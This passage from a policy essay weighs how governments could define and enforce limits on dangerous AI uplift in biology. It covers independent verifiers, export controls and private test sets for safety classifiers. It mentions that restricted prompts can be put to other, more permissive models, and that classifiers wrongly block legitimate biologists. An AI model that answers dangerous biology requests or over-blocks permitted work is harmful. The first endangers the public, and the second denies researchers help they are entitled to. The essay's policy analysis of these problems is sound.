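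Others doubt that any fixed rule could keep up. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman supports the FRONTIER Act and wants independent verifiers to compete with one another and be held accountable for real-world results. Competition could make verifiers faster and more inventive, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers. The government would therefore need a way to remove verifiers that miss serious problems.

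Government can block a model quickly, but writing a definition takes much longer. Export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and Fortune reports that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. By contrast, more than 14 months passed between the order on gain-of-function research and the policy that carried it out. A regulator with strong powers but no settled definition could easily block models without being able to tell developers what to change.

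A mistake in a centrally set rule would also affect everyone at once. A biologist wrongly blocked by one company can try another company's model, but that won't help if every company has to apply the same faulty rule. The Institute for Progress likewise warns against creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse.

Yet people with bad intentions can switch models too. The four models that Marshall and colleagues retested in July together answered about 60% of the restricted prompts. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, but Anthropic's strict boundary did not stop anyone from putting the same prompts to the other three.

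The case for a shared minimum standard is strongest for the most dangerous biology, where experts already agree on many of the topics it should cover and one permissive model can undo the restrictions on others. For AI research, people still disagree about what the harm is and how to measure it, so a binding definition written now would probably need replacing soon.

Before trying to define dangerous uplift, a regulator could take the narrower step of keeping a private set of dangerous and harmless biology requests. It could test a classifier on them after every major change and publish how often the classifier allows dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Companies could still rewrite their rules in weeks. CAISI or another body would need staff for this, but far fewer than it would need to judge every new model from scratch.
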